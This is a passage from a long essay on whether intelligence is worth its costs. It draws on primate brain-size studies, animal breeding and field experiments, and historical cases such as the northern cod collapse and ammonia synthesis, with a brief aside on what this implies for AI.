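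Freiberger (2012), in *Does it pay to be clever?*, puts the human brain at about 2 per cent of the body's mass and 20 per cent of its energy use. The share is much higher in the young, at about 52 per cent of resting energy in infants and about 66 per cent at its peak in childhood, according to Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, adds that the brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the rest of the body matures. Other apes do not give brain growth this priority. The energy the human brain needs may be why children stay small and vulnerable for so long.

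Most of this energy goes to upkeep, like the energy that Bhat and Redner's forager uses on its senses, so an animal cannot save much of it by thinking less. Figures in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) imply that a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of most other tissue, and that a 1.3-kilogram brain needs about 13 watts.

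### Opponents as the explanation

One answer is that animals need large brains to deal with each other. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that intellect has a social function, and in 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a collection on the idea. An animal that can deceive others, or see through their deceptions, gains food and mates that the others lose. If such animals leave more offspring, the next generation is harder to deceive, and its members need more intelligence than their parents did. This is premise 3, that an adaptive opponent keeps raising the amount of thinking required, except that the opponent adapts from one generation to the next rather than from one move to the next. Predators and prey might drive each other to evolve larger brains in the same way, although the prey may evolve speed or a shell instead.

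The best-known evidence is a correlation between group size and the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles much of perception and planning. An early study of 38 primate genera by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar linked a larger neocortex to larger groups. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien recalls finding the idea convincing as an undergraduate, before doing research that challenged it. Byrne and Nadia Corp reported in 2004 that primates with a larger neocortex also deceive each other more often.

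Group size is less direct evidence of antagonism than deception is, because a baboon's troop contains both its rivals and the companions that help it watch for leopards. Grabowski and colleagues point out that the social brain hypothesis, in its strict form, is that large brains help animals solve *ecological* problems through their social lives. Brain size could therefore correlate strongly with group size even if rivals had little to do with it.

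Freiberger describes a simulation by Luke McNally, Sam Brown and Andrew Jackson that shows how an arms race might start. Small neural networks met repeatedly and chose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators got 6 points each and two defectors got 2 each, but when a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. Some networks always made the same choice, and more complex ones took account of past meetings. A network's number of offspring depended on its points minus a penalty for intelligence. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was first emerging, and the networks then began competing to outsmart each other.

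A network gains nothing from intelligence against a population that always defects, the most hostile kind this game allows, because defecting is always the best reply. Intelligence became worthwhile once there were some cooperators to find, keep or cheat. If real brains evolved this way, they did so because other animals were worth dealing with and could respond, and those animals did not need to be antagonistic.

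### Food that is hard to get

The rival explanation is that intelligence evolved to help animals get food. Nuts have shells, grubs live under bark and roots are underground, so an animal has to work out that the food is there and how to reach it. Biologists call this extractive foraging. Sue Taylor Parker and Kathleen Gibson proposed in 1977 that tool use and related intelligence in capuchin monkeys and great apes were adaptations for feeding. Such skill can add foods to a diet, as in the previous section, where nuts became worth taking once the hunter had a stone.

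Food can also be hard to find. *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* (2014) describes the view that early primates lived on insects, nectar and flowers among the small branches of trees. These foods are rich but scattered and not always available, and an animal looking for them risks meeting a predator. A fruit eater has to remember which trees to visit and when.

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), Steven Pinker argues that plants and animals can improve their defences, such as poisons, shells, speed and concealment, only over generations. People reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap or a way of cooking out a toxin within a lifetime, and then teach it to others. Pinker thinks that cooperation and language evolved together with this reasoning, so he does not treat food and social life as competing explanations of human intelligence.

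On Pinker's account, how passive something is depends partly on who is after it. Deer and wolves have adapted to each other for equally long, but deer are much closer to passive against people with snares, because people can change their methods faster than deer can evolve. Similarly, extra memory helped Wakeling and Bak's simulated players most against a crowd that adapted slowly and uniformly. If Pinker is right, the benefits of high intelligence outweigh its drawbacks largely because most living things respond too slowly to defeat it. That is close to the reverse of step 4, the claim that only antagonism makes high intelligence worthwhile.

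### Diet and social life as predictors

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, tested the two explanations on more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. They sorted the species into leaf eaters, fruit eaters, those that eat both, and omnivores, which also eat animals. They measured social life by group size, social system and mating system. They controlled for body size, and also for ancestry because related species resemble each other. If twenty leaf-eating monkey species all inherited their diet and small brains from one ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

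Diet predicted brain size in primates, but the social measures did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, which fits poorly with the idea that resistance favours the evolution of intelligence. Many leaves contain toxins and tough fibre, whereas many plants benefit when animals eat their ripe fruit and scatter the seeds, so the larger-brained primates eat the less defended food. Leaf eaters seem to overcome plants' defences mainly with their digestive systems.

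In an account of the study for TheScienceBreaker, DeCasien and colleagues suggest that in humans, too, diet may have mattered at least as much as social life. Hunting and cooking require technology, and the researchers think selection for technical intelligence may have come first, with complex social skills developing later and building on it.

Grabowski and colleagues list 17 earlier studies that conflict on whether diet, group size or both matter for brain size. They argue that the usual statistical method assumes a species adapts instantly to its way of life, although a monkey whose ancestors recently began eating leaves may still have a fruit eater's brain. They tested 128 species with a method that allows for this delay and found that both diet and social life matter. Body size accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together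 explain roughly a third of what remains, or about 7 per cent of the total.

The social effect in their results came from mating systems. Over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, lineages in which both sexes have several mates within a group would evolve brains about three times as large as those of lineages in which males and females live apart and each male's range covers those of several females. Group size was the original evidence for the social brain, but doubling it would reduce brain size by about 2.7 per cent over the same period. Lemurs and their relatives probably account for that result.

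Grabowski and colleagues also interpret the effect of diet differently, because their results fit better with leaf eating having reduced brain size than with fruit eating having increased it. In one comparison, they estimate that a change to leaves would nearly halve brain size over the whole period, although the standard error is about four-fifths as large as the estimated effect. Leaf eaters need a large gut, which uses energy that would otherwise be available for the brain. Diet could therefore predict brain size because some foods leave more energy to spare, even if no food takes much intelligence to obtain. Grabowski and colleagues do not rule out the explanation that fruit eaters kept large brains because they needed them, while leaf eaters lost theirs because they did not. The correlation that DeCasien and colleagues found fits either explanation.

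Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found that social life and cooperation correlated consistently with the absolute size of the brain and the size of the neocortex, while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) found that the distance a species travels each day, a measure of how demanding its foraging is, predicted the size of the whole brain and of two neighbouring regions involved in planning and control. Population density, a measure of social demands, predicted the size of one of those regions about as well as distance did, but had no significant effect on the other.

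The answer may also differ between groups of animals. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that brain size was consistently linked to diet in primates, with some evidence for a link to social life, but in carnivores the most notable predictor was home range size. Carnivores seem a natural group in which to look for a race between predators and prey, but this result is little evidence for or against one, because a large home range might mean that prey are hard to catch or only that they are thinly spread.

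All these studies use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. This is reasonable within limits, since larger brains tend to have more neurons, but an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's. A correlation also doesn't show which trait influenced the other. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. Shultz and Dunbar defend the social explanation, but when they modelled the possible chains of cause, they found that the neocortex predicts group size. McElreath compares the approach to trying to understand racing cars by correlating engine size with the mass and shape of the car. He thinks it would be better to start from the physics and work out which combinations of parts would perform well.

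### A model of how humans paid for their brains

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models human brain evolution, which biologists cannot rerun by selective breeding as they can with fish. Each simulated female divides her energy at every age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn and remember skills, which bring in energy she can use for growth or offspring. The energy needed to maintain each tissue is based mostly on measurements of real people. Selection acts on how females divide their energy, and the model calculates the resulting brain and body masses in kilograms.

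In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female gets her energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. They varied the proportions of these challenges and looked for the mixture that produced a brain and body closest to those of a modern woman.

| Challenge | Example | Share in the best match | Effect on brain size when it replaces ecological challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | 60% | (baseline) |
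| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Competitive, between individuals | Outwitting a peer | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on the returns to skill |
| Competitive, between groups | Two peers against two others | 10% | Usually smaller |

With this mixture, the model gives an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, against about 1.3 in reality. The percentages are shares of the challenges that an individual faces, and the effects on brain size in the last column do not follow them. Cooperation makes up 30 per cent of the mixture but makes the brain smaller, because an individual can rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own. González-Forero and Gardner point to naked mole rats, which have the most specialised cooperative breeding of any mole rats and the smallest brains for their size.

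Competition produces arms races in the model, as the Machiavellian hypothesis predicts, but they do not lead to stable brains of human size. As everyone's brain grows, each individual finds it harder to get energy from the others. Eventually a large brain no longer brings in enough energy to maintain it, and an individual does better to stay small and reproduce early. In some runs brain size cycles, and in others it collapses. When returns to skill fall slowly, competition between individuals can favour brains larger than ours, but on bodies that are too small. McElreath's explanation for the contrast is that rivals can match an individual's gain in skill, while an ecological challenge does not evolve. The same was true of the equal contest in the previous section.

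This is the best quantitative evidence against conclusion (a). In the model, ecological challenges produced human-sized brains only when the returns to learning diminished slowly, so that someone who already knew a good deal about getting food could still gain by learning more. Conclusion (a) therefore depends on premise 2, that passive problems are soon solved well enough. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept returns high, because a young forager who can learn from everyone else's discoveries takes much longer to run out of useful things to learn. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) develops a related explanation, in which selection favoured brains that could store and manage what animals learn, alone or from each other.

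However, "ecological" challenges can include prey that tries to escape, such as an antelope being stalked. The model treats nature's difficulty as fixed, which is reasonable for buried roots but less so for game. The result therefore supports the claim that problems which do not escalate can make a large brain worth the energy it uses, but it does not show that 60 per cent of our ancestors' problems were of that kind.

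The percentages are values chosen to make the model fit, and nobody has observed how early humans divided their efforts. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come from data, and most of the others involve some choice or fitting by hand. McElreath notes that some predictions are sensitive to details, such as how skill turns into offspring, and that there are few measurements of how fast skills grow with age. The model also leaves out how culture spreads and changes. Because it covers only humans, he sees no clear lesson in it for other species.

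#### The later versions

In 2024, González-Forero revised the model to follow brain size through evolutionary time instead of calculating only its endpoint. In the new version, a harder ecology and slowly diminishing returns to learning still caused brains to grow from the size of those of australopithecines, the small-brained ancestors or near relatives of our genus, to that of modern humans' brains. One result bears directly on (a). When individuals faced both ecological and social challenges in the human proportions, large brains evolved only if their ancestors already had large bodies, a condition that was not needed when the challenges were ecological alone.

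In the new version, selection never favours brain size directly. Brains grow because, under these conditions, the genetic changes that enlarge them also tend to increase the number of mature egg follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the human brain in the model as a by-product of selection for fertility. They make clear that this follows from the simplifying assumption that survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, which leaves direct selection nothing else to act on. Hard ecology still produces large brains in the model, but the finding changes the explanation of how it does so.

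They also compared the model with fossils. Its path to the modern human brain matches the record fairly well, but it predicts that Neanderthals reach full brain size much too early, and its predicted brain mass for *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, swings implausibly between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. They call the model's results relatively uncertain because there are no rival models of the same kind yet for comparison. González-Forero is an author of all three papers, so the later work develops the 2018 result but is not an independent check on it.

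### From evolved brains to built ones

McElreath remarks at the start of his commentary that most organisms thrive without a brain. Many of them, such as grass and bacteria, have enemies, so the rarity of intelligence does not support (a). It might still suggest that the benefits of intelligence seldom justify the resources it uses, whether in an organism or a machine.

The commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* who pointed to this rarity applied that lesson to AI. Another commenter replied that natural selection spreads genes and keeps a trait only to the extent that it justifies the energy it uses. They argued that the absence of anything like a Saturn V rocket in nature does not show that rockets are a poor way to reach the Moon. They added that once people have a better design, they can copy it indefinitely, however much energy it took to find.

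The first commenter answered this well, arguing that an AI would not pursue intelligence for its own sake either. An AI built to make paperclips would make itself only as intelligent as was best for making paperclips. The commenter added that the relevant resources were those that intelligence keeps using up, and that copying a design does not reduce them. The other side responded that about two-thirds of the calories people eat go to the brain. The brain's share of resting energy use peaks near that level in childhood, but it is about 20 per cent in adults. The corrected figure makes intelligence appear to need less energy, though still a substantial amount.

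Kaura (2017) gives a longer reply to this kind of inference in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, written after Kevin Kelly asked in *Wired* what evidence there was that human intelligence was not already near the maximum. Kaura argues that many of the limits on human brains come from being animals. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. The brain has to stay cool and run on what its owner can eat. Neurons in the cortex are already close to the size below which they would start firing at random, and a much larger brain would be slowed by the time signals take to cross it. Selection also favoured people who got on well in groups, where being likeable can be an easier way to benefit from intelligence than being intelligent oneself.

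Natural selection also must proceed in small steps, each of which does at least about as well as the one before. This could trap a lineage of foragers like Bhat and Redner's, for which a very short detection range was slightly worse than none. A designer who understood the problem could build a longer, more useful range straight away. Some levels of intelligence may be rare in nature because no series of such steps leads to them, even if they would be well worth having.

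Designers also face some limits. A reader with a background in statistics commented on the essay that certain problems take a proven minimum number of steps to solve, and that nobody can learn more from a fixed set of data than it contains. These limits apply to passive problems and are a reason to expect diminishing returns that does not depend on biology. Kaura also concedes that brains still have strong advantages over supercomputers at many basic tasks. Designers can give a machine far more than 13 watts, but they still have to pay for the power.

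Premise 1 of the commenter's argument still holds, as does Ruth's rule for when to stop studying, applied to intelligence itself. The point at which a copper-mining machine should stop adding intelligence depends on the price of computing and the value of the copper, and the number of clever species isn't evidence about either.

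## Breeding and field experiments with animals

Comparisons between species can show which diets and ways of life go with large brains, but not what one animal gains or loses by being cleverer than its neighbours. Breeding experiments come closer to measuring this, because biologists can raise a line of animals that learn faster or have larger brains than others from the same stock, then compare the two groups' survival and offspring. They can also test ordinary animals, release them and see which are still alive some months later.

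### Flies that learn faster

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour learning. They offered the flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, and added bitter quinine to one of them. Several hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and favoured the flies that still avoided the one that had been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit between generations so that the flies could not evolve a dislike of one fruit instead. Within 20 generations, these flies learned faster and remembered longer than unselected flies from the same stock.

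In *When It Pays To Be Dumb* (2004), Carl Zimmer asks why wild flies had not already become better learners if it was this easy. Mery and Kawecki (2003) found a likely reason in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*. When larvae had to compete with ordinary larvae for yeast, fewer of those from the learning lines survived to adulthood. Larvae lay no eggs and so have no use for the skill, which makes their disadvantage a fixed cost of intelligence.

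Using the ability to learn also seems to reduce how many eggs flies lay. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2004), Mery and Kawecki put 100 flies in each of two cages for each of five lines bred for learning and five unselected lines. For 24 days, the flies in one cage had to learn each day which fruit was bitter with quinine, alternating between pineapple and orange. The flies in the other cage had the same food and timetable but no quinine. From about the twelfth day, flies from the learning lines that had these daily lessons laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with those that had none. The unselected flies given quinine showed no detectable learning and no such decline. Without lessons, the learning lines laid as many eggs as the unselected ones, so the reduction appeared only when the flies used their ability.

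Relative egg-laying declined strongly in only two of the five learning lines, and the other three showed no significant decline. In the worst-affected line, it fell by about a sixth with every two-day cycle, if the logarithms in the paper are to base 10, as its egg counts suggest. By the last six days, egg-laying had generally fallen most in the lines that still learned well. That would make sense if memory and egg production drew on the same limited supply of energy, but Mery and Kawecki had no direct evidence of this. They also considered whether flies that had learned to avoid both fruits were holding back their eggs, in which case confusion would explain part of the decline.

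Other breeding experiments selected for traits other than learning and found the same trade-off. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that long-lived flies were almost 40 per cent worse at learning early in life. *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites* describes flies that adapted to poor food and became worse learners, but survived better and developed faster.

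Faster learning can also do an animal little harm. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects. Wasps from lines bred for fast learning lived as long as the others and laid as many eggs. The only sign of harm was that their learning drifted back towards normal once the breeders stopped selecting for it. The harm may therefore depend on the species, or on how much food the animals have when researchers measure it.

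### Guppies with larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, selected directly for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents. From each group of 75 pairs, they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body size and another from the offspring of the 15 with the smallest, repeating this in three independent stocks. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in brain size relative to body size.

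Large-brained females did better on a learning test that involved numbers. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced about 15 per cent fewer offspring.

Biologists disagree about how much cleverer these fish are. Healy and Rowe challenged the inference that larger brains meant better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that this challenge was mistaken. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a later test of 96 females from the same lines, in which the rewarded choice kept switching. By then the lines had diverged further and differed by about 15 per cent in relative brain size and 12 per cent in the number of neurons, but brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

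#### Adding a predator

In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) then tested whether the larger brain helps against a predator. They built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, divided equally between large and small brains and between males and females. Almost all the fish survived the first six weeks, when they were left undisturbed. The researchers then added one pike cichlid, a predator that ambushes or stalks its prey, to each stream and counted the guppies every week for 13 weeks.

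| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females still alive | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males still alive | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Large-brained females were about 15 per cent more likely to survive than small-brained ones, but males showed no significant difference. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that this is because large-brained males in these lines are also more colourful and so easier for predators to see, which may have cancelled any survival benefit from their larger brains.

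This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that an opponent makes intelligence worthwhile, but the effect is modest. The survival gain roughly offsets the loss of offspring. A female that is 15 per cent more likely to survive but has 15 per cent fewer young comes out about 2 per cent behind. This estimate is crude because guppies breed repeatedly and the survival figure covers only 13 weeks, but it shows that a small change in either figure could decide whether a larger brain is worth having. The researchers also fed the fish nearly as much as they could eat. They think large brains might be more useful in the wild if they also help fish find food, though a hungrier fish has to spend longer in the open to feed a larger brain.

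Nobody watched closely enough to say how the large-brained females escaped. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) offers one possible explanation. Guppies often swim up to a predator and inspect it, which is informative but dangerous. When the researchers showed the fish a model predator, large-brained females spent less time inspecting it than small-brained ones. If this is how they survive, the cleverer fish benefit from needing less information before they keep away, and predicting the predator's next move matters little.

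A test with ordinary guppies gave a more mixed result, in which the link between brain size and survival depended on sex and body size. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, put 180 guppies at a time in a tank with a cichlid and waited until about one in six was left. Control fish were kept in transparent tanks alongside, where they could see and smell the predator but not be eaten. Among large females, the survivors had larger brains for their size than the controls, but among small females they had smaller ones, and males showed no difference.

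### Streams with and without predators

In Trinidad, waterfalls keep large predatory fish out of the upper parts of many streams. Other fish species live both above and below the falls, so biologists can compare populations of the same species that have lived with and without these predators for many generations. If predation favours larger brains, the fish below the falls should have them.

Vega-Trejo and colleagues describe a comparison in which male guppies from dangerous streams had heavier brains. But males raised in a laboratory with signs of a predator also developed heavier brains, so at least part of that difference may arise within a fish's lifetime. *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild* compared 16 guppy populations to test the prediction that more predators would mean larger brains. Guppies that lived with a greater mass of predatory prawns had larger brains for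 their size and a larger telencephalon, a region involved in learning and memory.

In killifish, the result is the opposite. Howell, Beston and colleagues (2020) report in *Coordinated evolution of brain size, structure, and eye size in Trinidadian killifish* that males from sites without predators have evolved larger brains for their size. In *Increased juvenile predation is not associated with evolved differences*, Beston, Broyles and Walsh (2017) found no evolved difference in the brains of adults from sites where guppies eat young killifish. Vega-Trejo and colleagues add that sticklebacks exposed to predators in experiments had smaller brains.

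Animals that face more predators do not reliably learn faster either. Zimmer describes a study by researchers at the University of Edinburgh of a relative of the guppy in streams that feed the Panama Canal. Fish from above the waterfalls, where there were few predators, solved a maze with food in it twice as fast as fish from below, which explored more of the maze. The researchers propose that a fish with few predators can concentrate on finding and defending the best feeding place, while one that lives among predators also has to know where they are and where to hide. If so, the maze measured single-mindedness as much as intelligence, and the slower fish may have been learning more about their surroundings than their maze times showed.

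All of these compare existing populations, which may differ in many ways besides their predators. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, instead used an experiment that changed the fish's surroundings. In 2008 and 2009, biologists moved guppies from one dangerous stream to four safer ones. Eight or nine years (about 15 generations) later, other researchers brought some of the descendants to a laboratory and bred them for at least two more generations, so that any difference between the groups would be inherited. Mitchell and colleagues expected the brains of the relocated populations to have shrunk, because the fish no longer needed to outwit predators and faced more competition for food.

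Brains had not shrunk significantly in any of the four relocated populations. Compared with fish from the original stream, brains were about 12 per cent larger in two populations, 6 per cent larger in a third (which could be chance) and essentially unchanged in the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues infer that selection on brain size was weak or inconsistent once the predators had gone. They suggest, in an explanation they call highly speculative, that food was plentiful while the new populations were still small, so the fish could support larger brains for a time. The two populations with the largest brains also took longest to fill their streams.

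These studies count against any simple rule that predators make animals evolve larger brains. They count less clearly against the broader claim about antagonism, because guppies soon crowd a stream without predators and compete with each other. Some biologists think such competition explains why killifish above the waterfall, where there are fewer predators, have larger brains. The relocated guppies fit that idea badly, though, since the populations that became crowded soonest changed least. A clean test of conclusion (a) would need a population that faces only passive food, and the streams have none.

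### Pheasants with a reliable feeder

The closest experiment to a test with easy food comes from Devon, England. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, raised pheasants from hatching and tested their learning before releasing them. Each chick first learned which of two kinds of covered well held a mealworm. The clue was the well's position in 2014 and the colour of its border in 2015. The researchers then switched the worms to the other kind and measured how quickly the chick reversed what it had learned. Biologists treat fast reversal as a sign of flexibility, since the animal has to stop doing something that used to work.

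At ten weeks old, the birds went into a large open-topped pen with unlimited food and water. They could leave whenever they liked, and there were 36 more feeders around the farm. The farm also had predators, probably mostly foxes. Of the 154 birds in the analysis, 76 were alive after 60 days, and these survivors had been about 30 per cent slower to reverse than the birds that died.

Madden and colleagues think that inflexibility itself may have helped the pheasants. Where food is plentiful and always in the same place, a bird can learn one feeder and stick to it, so it meets fewer foxes and has time to learn where to hide. A fixed routine was enough to feed these pheasants, and reconsidering where to eat may have harmed them, because a bird has to walk elsewhere to check for food and could meet a fox on the way.

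Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) calls the easy-food explanation the most likely one, but the study did not test it, which would require a second group of birds without feeders. Madden and colleagues also considered whether fast reversers had sacrificed some other ability, but these birds were, if anything, slightly quicker to learn the first association too. Another possibility was that fast reversers were bold birds that wandered into danger. They had been more exploratory as chicks, but exploration did not predict death, and among the survivors, fast reversers did not visit more feeders than slow ones. This last result also casts some doubt on the easy-food explanation, which depends on flexible birds moving around more.

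The effect was about the same size in both years, but taken separately, only the 2014 result was statistically significant. That year, the researchers presumed a bird dead once it stopped appearing on their cameras, whereas in 2015 they counted a bird as dead only if they had found its remains. The effect also applies to only one kind of intelligence. Quickly learning the *first* association was linked to better survival among heavier birds and worse survival among lighter ones.

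Learning can still help animals whose food is passive. Madden and colleagues cite work in which ants that learned routes faster belonged to colonies that found more food, and grasshoppers that learned quickly grew faster. In most such studies, the better learners do better. The pheasant results suggest only that flexibility can be a handicap when food is so easy to get that there is nothing to work out and looking for more is dangerous.

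### Animals that cannot choose how much to think

These animals cannot give up the abilities they have, just as the forager in Bhat and Redner's model uses energy on its senses at every step. A guppy cannot grow a smaller brain for a season without predators, and the flies in the daily lessons could not choose to stop remembering the bitter fruit so that they could lay more eggs. Ruth can stop studying her copper seam on the fourth day and keep her training for when she needs it, so an agent like her would avoid some of the losses in these experiments. The experiments are evidence about whether selection will build or keep an ability that uses a lot of resources, which is the subject of conclusion (a), but they are barely relevant to what an agent does once it has such an ability.

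These experiments do not support (c), the idea that an intelligent agent will leave passive things alone. The pheasants did not need to be clever to eat the grain, and if Madden and colleagues are right, the birds that thought least about their feeder were the ones that kept going back to it.

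## What people have done with resources that could not respond

Unlike the guppies and flies, people can choose which problems to think about, and they can use an ability for something other than its original purpose. If conclusion (c) were right, and intelligent agents left passive things alone, history should contain valuable resources that people could have exploited cheaply but ignored. The cod off Newfoundland, the nitrogen in the air and the gold in the sea are three well-documented test cases.

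### Northern cod

In the century before 1950, people caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador, according to a Government of Canada paper, and the stock showed no obvious sign of decline. Cod are less passive than ore, since they can swim away from danger and their descendants can evolve. But a cod doesn't know what a ship's captain is planning. Cod also take several years to mature, so if a new fishing method spreads within a decade or two, they have only a few generations to evolve a defence.

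Sonar, which locates things underwater by their echoes, gave fishers a new way to find cod. Engineers built the first successful echo sounders just before the First World War to measure the depth of the sea, which does not react to being measured. The threat from German submarines then led to much faster progress. The French physicist Paul Langevin and the Russian Constantin Chilowsky produced a sound transmitter that a ship could carry, and by 1919 navies were installing such devices on warships.

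The technology took about thirty years to pass into ordinary fishing. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Between World War I and World War II* recounts that in the 1920s the French navigator Raymond Rallier du Baty noticed odd signals on his echo sounder over the Grand Banks, the shallow fishing grounds off Newfoundland, and attributed them to a school of cod. In 1929 K. Kimura published the first successful experiment in detecting fish by sound, in Japan. Companies began selling sonar to commercial fishers soon after the Second World War, according to *The Development of SONAR as a Tool in Marine Biological Research*, and whalers began using it in the Southern Ocean. In 1954 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea held its first meeting on echo sounding as an aid to fishing, and *Acoustic applications in fisheries science* reports that the technique flourished in the 1960s.

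Sonar was therefore developed largely to find an enemy, and fishers then used it to find prey. A submarine commander who learns how a ship is searching can change tactics, but cod returned the same kind of echo every season, so fishers could keep using what they had learned. The agent in the worked example likewise gained most from the passive prize.

The catch of northern cod reached 810,000 tonnes in 1968, more than three times the earlier average. By 1978 it had fallen to 139,000 tonnes. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* reports that the spawning stock fell by at least 93 per cent, from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes in 1992. That year Canada imposed a moratorium on commercial fishing for northern cod, which put 30,000 people out of work, according to Hakai Magazine.

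#### How much of this was sonar

Sonar arrived in the cod fishery along with other changes. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) describes factory trawlers that could work in any season and most weather, found cod on their spawning grounds with sonar, dragged huge nets along the seabed, and filleted and froze the fish on board. About 200 of these ships fished off Newfoundland. Sonar reduced the time they spent searching, but without freezers they could have kept only a limited amount of their catch.

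Sonar is also less useful for finding cod, which often feed near the seabed. According to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Fish detection instruments*, an echo sounder cannot pick out fish very close to the bottom because the echo from the seabed masks theirs. Fishers could buy sonar more than a decade before the catch peaked, and the catch rose fastest when factory trawlers arrived. This suggests that the ships mattered more than the sonar, though the catch figures cannot separate their effects because the largest ships also had sonar.

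The fishers also had rivals. Foreign fleets, mainly from the Soviet Union, Spain, France and Portugal, took about 80 per cent of the 1968 catch, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. If a Soviet captain left a school of cod to breed, a Spanish captain might catch it instead. As in Tom's mine, people were competing with their neighbours, and here the competition made things worse for the cod.

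In 1977 Canada extended its control of fishing to 200 miles from the coast, which ended open access, but the stock still collapsed over the next fifteen years. Probe International, an advocacy group, blames politics for destroying the fishery. A model reported in Hakai Magazine gives some independent support to the idea that better decisions could have prevented the collapse. In the model, which is based on catch records going back to 1508, the stock stays fairly stable until industrial trawling begins in the 1960s, and could have supported a fishery to this day with longer-term planning. Fishing may not explain the whole decline, however. Rose (2000) describes a polarised debate over how much of it was due to fishing and how much to changes in the environment.

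If the model is right, people thought hard enough about cod to catch nearly all of them, but keeping a stock worth fishing would have taken more thought. Catching fish is easier than setting a safe quota, which requires estimating how many fish remain when nobody can see them, and then persuading people to catch fewer than they could. A passive resource can therefore be harmed because an agent thinks too little about it. Someone who took (b), the claim that agents think little about passive things, as a reason to believe (c) would expect the opposite.

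### Nitrogen from the air

Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but plants cannot use it in that form. Around 1900, farmers relied mainly on saltpetre from Chile and ammonium sulphate, a by-product of turning coal into coke, for nitrogen fertiliser. The British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that supplies were running short. By 1913 Germany was buying about a third of Chile's production, according to Robert Schwankner's 1985 article in Kultur & Technik, the magazine of the Deutsches Museum.

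People could already capture nitrogen from air by passing electrical discharges through it, but this used too much energy. Another possibility was to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) points out that this looks about as simple as making water from hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists knew of the reaction at the start of the nineteenth century, but they took over a hundred years to make it work on an industrial scale, even though nothing was trying to stop them.

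Between 1903 and 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber and his assistants worked out the conditions needed to synthesize ammonia. On 2 July 1909, his apparatus produced about 100 cubic centimetres of liquid ammonia in front of Alwin Mittasch, a chemist from BASF. BASF then had to turn the laboratory device into a factory. Mittasch's colleague Carl Bosch took charge of the high-pressure equipment, and Mittasch led the search for a better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up.

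In his Nobel lecture, Bosch (1932) said that 24 small test units ran day and night for years and that the number of separate tests grew to 20,000. Tokyo Tech reports more than 10,000 experiments before the team succeeded with an iron catalyst. Bosch's total is probably higher because it includes later work to maximize the catalysts' efficiency. Both figures count tests, so the number of different catalysts was presumably smaller. Test reactors often exploded, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*.

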